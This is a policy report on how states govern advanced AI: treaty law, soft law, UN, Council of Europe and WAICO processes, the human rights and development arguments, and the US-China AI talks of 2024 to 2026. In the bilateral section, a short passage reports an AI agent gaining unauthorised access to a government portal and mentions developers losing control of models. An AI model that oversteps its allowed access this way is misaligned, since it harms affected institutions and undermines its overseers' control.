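# Multilateral, Bilateral and Club Governance of Advanced AI, and Whether Non-Binding Agreements Become Binding

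## What binds a state, and where AI rules are negotiated

International governance of advanced AI covers the agreements, institutions and informal understandings through which states try to influence how companies and governments build and use the most capable general-purpose AI models. States pursue it in three kinds of setting. Multilateral bodies, such as the United Nations, are open in principle to every state or to all members of a large organisation. Bilateral talks involve two states, most importantly the United States and China, where the leading developers are. Clubs, also called minilateral groups, consist of a few states that choose their own members and can withhold some of the benefits from outsiders.

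Nearly all agreements between states on AI so far are non-binding declarations, resolutions, principles and pledges, which create no duties under international law. Some observers expect these texts to become binding law, as a number of declarations in other fields have. Others think the texts will stay non-binding, or that national law will regulate AI instead. Following this disagreement requires knowing what binds a state.

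### How a treaty comes to bind

Governments negotiate a text, adopt it, and send representatives to sign it. Signing seldom makes a state a party to an important treaty. It announces an intention to join and, under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, obliges the state only to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Ratification, which some treaties call acceptance or approval, is the state's final consent and usually requires a domestic procedure. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The British government must lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before it can ratify, according to *International CoE Convention on AI* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Covington. The treaty enters into force when enough states have ratified it, and it then binds only those states.

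Two AI agreements are partway through this process. One would found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and will host in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed it on 16 July 2026, and it needs only three ratifications to enter into force (Magliveras, 2026). China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Russia's government published its acceptance on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. By early December, no third state was publicly known to have ratified or accepted the agreement, so it appears to be one short.

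The other is an AI convention from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in September 2024. Its threshold for entering into force is higher. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council members, and it takes effect at the start of the first month after a three-month wait. In August 2026 Magliveras counted no ratifications, so the convention could be in force in early December only if five signatories had ratified it in the last week of August.

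A low ratification threshold lets an agreement take effect quickly, but with few states bound by it. WAICO would legally exist after three ratifications, but its founding agreement would bind only those three states, however many others had signed. Magliveras thinks its future would be in doubt if no more states then ratified.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sets out the main consequences of a treaty being in force. A state must carry out the treaty in good faith even where its domestic law conflicts, and it may not drop the duty because its preferences have changed. A state harmed by a breach can bring a legal claim and ask for reparation. If it gets none, it may take proportionate measures, such as withdrawing an equivalent trade concession. Under a non-binding text, it can complain and apply political pressure, but it has no legal claim.

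Many binding treaties still let a party leave after a notice period, which for WAICO is at least a year. Most arms control agreements let a state withdraw if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

Whether a document is binding depends on the parties' intent, not its title. Abbott and colleagues point out that lawyers presume a significant agreement between states to be binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. This is why so many declarations include an explicit disclaimer.

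### General Assembly resolutions and custom

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, has adopted several resolutions on AI. The UN Charter allows the Assembly to discuss issues, make recommendations and run the UN's internal affairs. This last power was enough for resolution 79/325 of August 2025, which set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly cannot order a state to license AI models or open a data centre to inspectors, even if all the members agree. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) records that states adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, but that it does not oblige any of them to regulate AI in a particular way. The UN Security Council can impose duties, as it did when it ordered weapons inspections in Iraq, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each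 veto its decisions.

States can also become bound more slowly, through customary international law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Governments have long received visiting presidents with an honour guard, but this is not customary law because nobody thinks the law obliges them to do it. A customary rule binds even states that never signed anything, except those that objected persistently while the rule was forming.

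Resolutions can contribute to this process because they are evidence of what states believe the law to be. Abbott and colleagues observe that non-binding declarations can, over time, shape what states do and what they expect of each other, and so lead to custom or harder agreements. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948, contributed to custom in this way. Lawyers disagree sharply about how much legal weight such texts carry and how soon they acquire it. Some have argued for "instant custom", in which a declaration with wide enough support becomes law almost immediately.

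Magliveras writes that the UN's current AI initiatives "cannot lead to hard law AI regulation". That goes too far as a statement about international law, given the history of the Universal Declaration, but it is fairer as a description of what the new bodies are for. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page describes the Dialogue's task as discussing cooperation and sharing lessons, and does not mention drafting a treaty. Customary law on advanced AI also has little basis so far, because private companies do most of the development and custom depends on the conduct of states. The relevant practice would be how governments regulate those companies and whether they do so from a sense of international duty.

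### Obligation, precision and delegation

Agreements differ in more ways than whether they bind. Abbott and colleagues use "legalization" to mean how law-like an arrangement is, and they divide it into three dimensions, each a matter of degree.

Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds a state, so that the general rules and procedures of international law apply to its conduct. The scale runs from unconditional duties, through duties with escape clauses and duties only to "endeavour", to texts in which states expressly deny any intent to be bound.

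Precision is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. A precise rule leaves only narrow questions of interpretation. The vaguest wording makes it impossible to determine whether a state has complied.

Delegation means that states give third parties authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. It ranges from a court with binding judgments to a forum for negotiation, with arbitration, mediation and monitoring bodies in between.

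In principle, negotiators can combine any level of legal obligation with any level of precision and delegation. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, was moderately precise and expressly non-binding.

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) defines hard law as binding, precise obligations with suitable delegation to a third party. It counts an arrangement as soft law if it is weaker in one or more of obligation, precision and delegation, so a vague treaty is also soft law. Many lawyers use "soft law" only for texts that create no legal duty, and that is its meaning here.

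Two invented clauses show how far these qualities can separate. Suppose that a treaty in force contains this sentence, and that the parties have agreed to settle any dispute by consulting one another:

> Each Party shall ensure that developers of advanced AI take appropriate measures against serious risks to the public.

Suppose also that a group of states adopts a declaration, headed "not legally binding", with this one:

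> Each participating state will test for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities in every model trained on its territory with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and will publish a summary within 30 days of the model's release.

A small secretariat puts out a yearly list of the states that met the deadline.

The treaty clause scores high on obligation because "shall ensure" is unconditional. It scores low on precision because "appropriate" and "serious" could mean almost anything, and low on delegation because no outsider can rule on what they mean. Abbott and colleagues put the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in the same category. The testing pledge scores as low as possible on obligation but high on precision. It scores modestly on delegation because the secretariat can monitor and publish but cannot make decisions.

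A government that does nothing under the treaty can maintain that its existing consumer law is an appropriate measure. Another party may bring a legal claim, but there is no one to decide it. If the same government does nothing under the pledge, it appears on a public list of states that missed the deadline, but it has broken no law. Which clause is more likely to change its behavior depends on how much it minds the embarrassment and whether it was going to test the models anyway. The three scores do not measure this, because Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance and the strictness of a rule out of their definition of legalization, so that researchers could investigate whether legalization improves compliance instead of assuming it. They considered it an open question whether binding form makes much difference in practice when no third party has authority, but they saw states'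 careful wording of agreements as a sign that governments believe it does.

Precision has drawbacks as well. If a rule sets a numerical threshold, developers know how large a model they can train without triggering the test. Abbott and colleagues point out that drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. Delegation can also make up for vagueness. The original competition rules of the European Economic Community were mostly imprecise, but European courts had authority to interpret them and over time produced a detailed body of law. The invented treaty clause might develop in the same way if a court had authority to interpret it.

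### Four things "binding" can mean

When someone claims that an AI declaration has led, or will lead, to a binding commitment, the claim can mean any of four things.

1. A treaty. States put the content of the declaration into an agreement and ratify it. It binds the ratifying states towards one another, and the date on which it starts to do so is a matter of public record.
2. Customary law. States come to follow the content generally and regard it as law. This reaches states that signed nothing, but the moment at which it happens is hard to identify and easy to contest.
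3. National law. A legislature or regulator writes the content into its own rules, as many countries did when they incorporated the Universal Declaration into their constitutions. National law binds companies and people directly, with courts and fines behind it. The state owes nothing to other states as a result, and a later legislature can repeal it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 belongs under this heading too, although it applies across a whole bloc.
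4. A condition of trade or contract. A lender, buyer or exporter makes compliance a term of the deal. The World Bank's policies on environmental assessment, for instance, become legally binding when the Bank writes them into a loan agreement. A government could do the same with AI by requiring certain safety tests in its purchasing contracts, or certain security standards from foreign buyers of advanced chips. The duty reaches only those who want the deal.

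A declaration can fail on one of these counts and succeed on another. For example, a parliament may copy a definition into a statute from a summit text that never came close to becoming a treaty. Each case also requires evidence that the declaration contributed to the outcome, because governments sometimes pass laws they were already planning.

### The forums

Eight forums recur in arguments about governing advanced AI, and two of them, Pax Silica and WAICO, are recent enough to need an introduction. Pax Silica is an American-led group concerned with supply chains for chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, counts seven signatories in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the EU's signature as "committing" it to work with partners. That commitment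 is political, and *Pax Silica*, an analysis by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, classes the document as a non-binding declaration of intent. WAICO had 38 founding states by November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that its members are mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

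| Forum | Members | Legal status of its AI texts, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 193 states | Non-binding resolutions; no AI treaty in force |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; some others may join its AI convention | Treaty, open for signature since 2024; no ratifications as of August 2026 |
| OECD | About 40 mostly high-income states | Non-binding recommendation |
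| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part | Voluntary principles and code of conduct |
| AI summits (since 2023) | Whichever states the host invites | Non-binding declarations |
| US-China talks | Two states | No AI treaty |
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories as of August 2026 | Non-binding declaration |
| WAICO | 38 founding states; open to all | Treaty; two known consents of the three it needs |

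The legal status of an agreement can't be reliably inferred from the type of forum that produced it. The UN has the widest membership but no AI treaty in force, and the G7, a club of seven, is so informal that Abbott and colleagues put it in their lowest category of legalization, alongside spheres of influence. Neither treaty in the table came from the UN or the G7. WAICO's membership rule makes it multilateral, although a single government devised it. The firmest duties Magliveras identifies in its founding agreement are to pay an annual contribution and to give notice before leaving.

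## The case for inclusive multilateral rules based on human rights and sustainability

Supporters of a universal approach want every state to help set rules for AI, usually through the United Nations, with existing human rights law as the common standard. They also want the rules to address AI's effects on poorer countries and the environment. António Guterres, the outgoing UN Secretary-General, has made this case in speeches throughout 2026. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) makes it at greater length. It is the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group formed in 2023 to advise on international AI governance. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research and advocacy group, bases its case mainly on human rights. Most developing countries speak through the Group of 77 and China, a negotiating bloc with more than 130 members.

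Their proposals stop well short of a world AI regulator. The Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a technical standards exchange, a capacity-building network and fund, a data framework, and a small UN office to coordinate them. The panel and the dialogue now exist. Supporters differ on how much should be binding. The Group of 77 (2026) told a preparatory meeting on 8 May that "voluntary approaches alone are insufficient to address systemic risks", but asked for full respect for national sovereignty and "policy space" (a government's freedom to choose its own policies).

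### A say for those affected

The argument from legitimacy is that people should have some say in decisions that affect them. Since decisions by a few AI developers and their governments affect people nearly everywhere, people outside those few countries should, on this argument, have a say in the rules. Guterres opened the Global Dialogue in July by describing AI as an experiment on the world's societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. In New Delhi in February, he had argued that a few wealthy countries or billionaires must not determine AI's future alone, as summarised in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026).

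The main evidence that most countries lack a say is the Advisory Body's count of which of the 193 UN member states had joined each of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. The seven were the OECD and G20 AI principles (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024), a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024) summits. A state counted as having joined if it had endorsed the relevant document, but belonging to the European Union or the African Union was not enough by itself.

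By this measure, 118 states, or 61%, were party to none of the seven. Another 44 had joined one or two. Only the G7 members had joined all seven.

| UN regional group | States party to none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

The regional pattern is striking, but the totals depend on which initiatives are counted. The Advisory Body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, so counting either as an endorsement by every member would have reduced the 118 to zero. The omission is reasonable if the aim is to measure who takes part in AI diplomacy outside the UN, and the Body labelled its figures that way. People who quote the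 number without the label make it sound as if 118 states had no part in any AI diplomacy. We learn very little from the other headline figure, that only seven states had joined all seven initiatives, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement that only seven states could have joined.

The count is also more than two years old. France and India have hosted AI summits since then, and WAICO's founders come mostly from the regions at the top of the table. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, noted that India and the African Union had shaped the Paris summit's outcomes, but estimated that more than 100 countries had no meaningful voice.

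The conclusion does not by itself support a forum of states, because a government's seat gives its people a say only if the government represents them, and many do not. Giving states equal votes is also an odd way to weigh the people affected, since Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India. Supporters partly answer these objections by inviting civil society and technical experts as well as governments. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), its statement to the July meeting, described this broad participation as "an essential precondition" for the results to be relevant.

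### Cross-border effects and compliance

The Advisory Body also bases its case on how AI is produced and sold. Minerals and training data come from many countries, and developers release general-purpose models to users around the world. A decision in one country can therefore harm people in another, and no single government has authority over the whole chain. The Body concludes that the need for global governance is "irrefutable". Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, reached the same conclusion in an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026).

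The premises are sound, but they establish only that states need to cooperate, not how many need to. A rule about testing the most capable models could cover most of those models even if only the United States and China adopted it. Wide membership matters more if companies or users can escape a rule by moving, which the Advisory Body calls a "race to the bottom". Moving is hard for a company training a very large model because few places have enough chips and electricity. It is much easier for someone offering a harmful service built on a model that anyone can download.

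Another argument for inclusive rules is that more states would comply with them. Governments would apply most international AI rules through their own laws and regulators. They are less likely to adopt rules they had no part in writing, and some could not afford to apply them. Rules made without most states would therefore have large gaps in coverage. On 13 May 2026 the Group of 77 warned against imposing standards "that many countries may lack the capacity to implement", and asked for a bigger role for developing countries in the bodies that write technical standards.

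Governments often adopt rules that others wrote when trade gives them a reason to. Brazil's 2018 data protection law follows much of the EU's, although Brazil had no vote on the EU law. This weakens the claim that states will ignore rules made without them. But states also need the capacity to enforce the rules they adopt. A regulator with no one able to test a model cannot enforce a testing rule, even if its government helped to write it.

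### Access and capacity

For most developing countries, this shortage of capacity is the main issue. In July the Group of 77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue", and the *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, used almost the same words. They argue that a country can benefit from AI, or regulate it, only if it has computing power, data, reliable electricity and skilled people. A few countries and companies hold most of these resources, and poorer states cannot catch up on their own. A universal forum lets those states put the problem on the agenda and seek money and technology to address it.

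The Group asked for four things in July:

1. Permanent support for capacity-building, including help for universities and regulators as well as training courses.
2. Voluntary funding arrangements for that work.
3. A Dialogue that matches countries with partners and technical help, in addition to hosting discussion.
4. Better coordination among UN bodies.

It had earlier asked for technology transfer "on concessional and preferential terms", meaning on easier terms than the market offers. Guterres told delegates in Geneva that AI, if widely shared, "could compress decades of development into years", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026).

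The Group accepts that transparency, human oversight and safeguards against discrimination are essential, but insists that "concrete support" must come with them. One possible bargain is for richer states to provide computing power and expertise, and for poorer ones to adopt and enforce common safeguards. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty rests partly on a similar exchange, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a promise of cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology.

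The UN owns very little of what developing countries want. According to CADE, a digital policy project, two civil society coalitions from the Global South told the Dialogue that American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. A UN forum can ask those companies and their governments to share that capacity, but it cannot force them to. Some of the Group's requests also conflict with existing policy. In May it criticised measures that "restrict technology flows", which would describe American export controls on advanced chips. Washington keeps those controls for security reasons and is unlikely to give them up in exchange for a development programme.

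### What human rights treaties already require

The human rights argument is that much of the law needed to govern AI already exists. More than 170 states have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and a similar number have ratified the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. These binding treaties from 1966 apply whatever technology a state uses, so their bans on discrimination cover a state's software as well as its officials. Supporters conclude that negotiators can start by working out what existing obligations mean for AI, rather than having to persuade governments to accept a whole new set.

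In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, written for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue for inclusive multilateral rules based on human rights and sustainability. They cite a 2021 report in which the UN human rights office recommended that states ban AI applications that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. The office also recommended moratoriums on the sale and use of systems that pose a high risk to human rights. They see the report as a foundation for later campaigns for "red lines", uses of AI that would be forbidden everywhere.

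Under the civil and political covenant, a state must respect rights in its own conduct and ensure that people in its jurisdiction can enjoy them. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, said in 2004 that a state can breach the second duty by failing to take reasonable steps to prevent, investigate or remedy harm by private parties. The committee added that the covenant does not directly bind those parties under international law.

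If a welfare ministry uses an AI system that wrongly rejects claims from one ethnic group more often than claims from others, the state has breached its own duty not to discriminate and owes the claimants a remedy. If a bank's lending model discriminates in the same way, the bank has not broken the covenant, because it is not a party. The state may have broken it, however, if it had no adequate law against such discrimination or failed to enforce the law it had.

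The duties are much less definite for advanced AI. Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The right to life arguably requires the state to take precautions, but the covenant doesn't specify which tests the state should require or how dangerous a model must be before the state blocks its release. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the covenant is high on obligation and low on precision. It is also fairly low on delegation, because the committee can publish its views on a complaint but cannot enforce them. If states built on the covenants, they would not have to negotiate the basic obligation, but they would still have to agree on the details, and for frontier models most of the negotiation would be about those.

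*AI and human rights*, by Cortés Roshdestvensky, quotes David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, who distinguishes the "obligations of States" from the "responsibilities of private actors". The main statement of those responsibilities is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, companies should identify ways their business could harm people's rights, act on what they find, and help remedy any harm they cause. The Principles create no legal duty, but national law can. France, for example, has required its largest companies since 2017 to publish and carry out plans for preventing serious human rights abuses.

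UN experts acknowledge that this leaves gaps. In June 2025 Lyra Jakulevičienė, who chaired the UN working group on business and human rights, presented a report on how governments and companies buy and use AI. GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group on the Issue of Human Rights* (2025) reports that she described a very urgent need to protect rights and address regulatory gaps.

The premise that governments have "already accepted" these duties is weakest for the United States and China, the two states with the leading AI developers, where it would be most useful. The United States has ratified the civil and political covenant but not the economic and social one, and China has done the opposite, so neither covenant binds both states.

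The other limit is territorial. If an American company's model harms people in Kenya, Kenya must protect them but may have little power over the company. The United States has long maintained that its duties under the civil and political covenant do not apply outside its territory. Some UN experts read the covenants more broadly, but their interpretations do not bind governments. Human rights law therefore deals fairly well with a government's use of AI on its own population, but much less well with the cross-border harms that supporters of global rules emphasise.

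Some human rights lawyers want new law for these reasons. Yuval Shany, a former member of the Human Rights Committee, has proposed an international AI bill of human rights. According to the Accelerator Fellowship Programme's *Professor Yuval Shany extends global dialogue*, his white paper makes a case for international legal standards. The EU made a more limited request in its statement *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It called for a mechanism to track whether states put agreed principles into practice, so that human rights commitments lead to "measurable accountability at national level".

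### Energy, water and minerals

The environmental argument resembles the one about legitimacy. It is that some of the burden of AI's use of electricity, water and minerals falls on countries that gain little from the technology, and that those countries should have a say in how the burden is measured and shared. In April 2026 the Group of 77 complained that the draft programme for the Dialogue left out the subject. Without giving figures, it asked for a discussion of data centres' effects on energy and water, and of the critical minerals used in AI, "which often originate in the Global South".

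Official estimates mostly cover data centres of every kind, so AI accounts for only part of the totals. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world total, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, not counting the water used to generate their electricity. According to the US Geological Survey, the Democratic Republic of the Congo mined roughly three-quarters of the world's cobalt in 2024, but batteries use far more of it than AI does.

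These figures support only part of the claim that poorer countries bear the burden. The energy agency found that the United States, China and Europe accounted for about 85% of data centres' electricity use in 2024. Strained power grids and local water shortages are therefore mainly problems for richer countries and China at present, and national or local regulators can deal with them. Mining damage, however, falls heavily on some developing countries. Greenhouse gas emissions are the strongest reason for international rules because they affect everyone, wherever the data centre is.

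A common way of reporting energy and water use would be a modest first step, since governments cannot compare companies that measure them differently. Guterres has asked the major AI companies to disclose their systems' full environmental footprint and to run all data centres on renewable energy by 2030, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026). Hickok and colleagues report that he also announced an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative at the Dialogue.

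Supporters connect this to the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015. The 17 goals include reducing poverty, protecting the environment and improving health and education by 2030. AI might speed up progress on several of them, for example through better diagnosis or crop forecasts, but it could also make the environmental goals harder to reach. The Group of 77 wants more computing capacity in developing countries and less environmental damage from AI. Those aims are compatible only if the new data centres have clean power and enough water, which would require funding on top of what the Group is already seeking.

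### Rights and access at the July 2026 Dialogue

Not all supporters of universal rules put human rights first. Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, who compared the statements governments made to the July meeting for EJIL: Talk!, conclude that the need for a global approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions". They found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements from the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye, Japan, or the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia lead. The EU, Australia and Uruguay, by contrast, explicitly called for AI "grounded in international human rights law".

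Japan's place in the first group shows that this is not simply a division between rich and poor countries. Uruguay fits such a division even less well, because its delegation left human rights out of the statement it delivered for the Group of 77 but included them when it spoke only for Uruguay. A text for more than 130 governments and China has to omit whatever some of them dislike, so an omission is poor evidence of what any one member thinks.

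The Group's 13 May statement had ended with a commitment to AI that "respects human rights". But human rights were on that session's agenda, and even then the Group's main point about them was that AI must comply with international law. In July it again asked for respect for international law and for safeguards against discrimination. The Group seems willing to accept general legal language, but it does not make human rights the basis of its position.

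Ayalew and his co-authors think that universal access to AI, along with the capacity to govern it, is the theme that "could actually deliver some commitments". It came up repeatedly in the statements and fits the UN's work on development. Their view is plausible as an account of what governments want to discuss, but commitments would also need money, and the Group's own proposals rely on voluntary funding. Access is still politically easier than rights, because a government can receive computing power without letting outsiders examine how it treats its citizens.

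Those who want both access and rights reply that the two support each other. The economic and social covenant gives this argument a legal basis. Its Article 15, reproduced in the AI & Human Rights Index's *Right to Fair and Equitable Access to AI Benefits* (2025), recognises everyone's right to "enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". On this view, a country that asks for help with AI is asking for help to fulfil a human right. The southern coalitions that complained about the concentration of data centres agree. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) calls for "rights-based development" that respects the planet's environmental limits.

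The reply works well for rights to health, education and a decent standard of living, which AI could help governments to provide. But Article 15 does not say how much any country must share, and the covenant lets states realise such rights progressively, within their available resources. The United States, which has much of the technology to share, has not ratified the covenant.

Privacy and free expression are harder to fit into this argument, because computing power that improves a health service can also be used to monitor dissidents. The Group of 77 listed surveillance among its concerns in May. Access to computing power would reliably support these rights only if donors attached conditions, such as independent oversight of police systems, and recipients accepted them. Governments that insist on sovereignty and policy space have good reason to refuse such conditions.

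## The case for starting with the United States and China

Supporters of a bilateral approach want the United States and China to agree on how to handle the gravest risks of advanced AI before, or at least alongside, any wider negotiation. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two governments can cooperate on practical matters while they compete. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing forum with a narrow agenda. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, has argued that stricter regulation of frontier AI would require the two countries to cooperate, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

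Few of these people expect a treaty soon. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes a Tsinghua scholar who calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She would start with technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises that simulate crises, shared terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents.

### Why two states might manage what 193 cannot

Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. A testing rule adopted by only the United States and China could therefore cover most of the leading models, whereas a rule that both rejected would cover hardly any, however many other states adopted it.

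This advantage shrinks with time. Training a model of a given capability gets cheaper each year, so developers elsewhere eventually catch up, and anyone with enough hardware can run a model once its developer has published it for download. A bilateral rule could deal with new dangers when they first appear, but other states would have to join later for it to keep working.

Bargaining is simpler between two governments. An American proposal has to satisfy only Beijing, whereas a single delegation can hold up a text that UN members want to adopt by consensus. Two governments can also trade concessions across subjects. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue of 2026 within their regular economic and trade consultations, which also covered tariffs, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials took about four months to arrange that dialogue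 after the leaders agreed to it, while the UN took eleven months to get from resolution 79/325 to the first Global Dialogue. The difference in speed is a modest advantage, since both processes had so far produced little more than a forum for discussion. A two-party negotiation also stops as soon as either party loses interest.

Supporters also expect the two governments to share information that neither would give to a large forum. If a company loses control of a model, its government may need to warn others quickly without telling the world how to repeat the accident. But each of the two governments most wants to hide its weaknesses from the other, so the argument is strongest for incidents in which silence would be more dangerous than disclosure.

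ChinaTechNews.com reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had ordered an attack, and a prompt warning could stop them from retaliating for an accident. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told ThePrint that both governments want to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. Samm Sacks of New America, another think tank, expected limited results from the talks but thought a channel for sharing observations and monitoring incidents would be an important start.

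Each government can also punish the other directly. The United States controls exports of advanced chips that Chinese companies want, and China controls exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In a large group, states may leave punishment to others because it also hurts the state that imposes it. A member that retaliates by leaving the group also harms the members that kept their word. Neither problem arises between two states, but the injured one still has to notice the breach. That is easy if the other cancels a meeting, but harder if it fails to report an AI incident, which a government could keep secret for months.

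### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

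*China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, suggests that Washington wanted the talks to be a specialised channel for managing risks, while Beijing saw them more as a "cooperation pillar" that would help stabilise the whole relationship. A government with Beijing's view has a reason to continue the talks even when they produce few technical results, but also to suspend them when relations sour.

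Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as "modest". A second round seemed likely for a while. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI* reports that China's account of an August 2024 meeting between its top diplomat, Wang Yi, and the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, pointed to one. No second round took place under Biden, and Xiao notes that the two governments then went more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

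When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The understanding required little change from the United States, which had adopted the same policy for its own forces in 2022, but American officials had been publicly urging China to match that policy. Asia Society, writing before the new talks began, called the understanding "the only concrete bilateral AI understanding to date".

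### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

The Geneva channel did not continue under Donald Trump. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who advised Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and found them "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. By May 2026 their attitude had changed. The same article reports that Mythos, a powerful new model from Anthropic, had alarmed officials in both capitals, who were discussing an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing.

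On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the two leaders had agreed during the visit to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

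The White House published its account of what the leaders had agreed as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Their passages on AI are only three sentences long and match almost word for word.

| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
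|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
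| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

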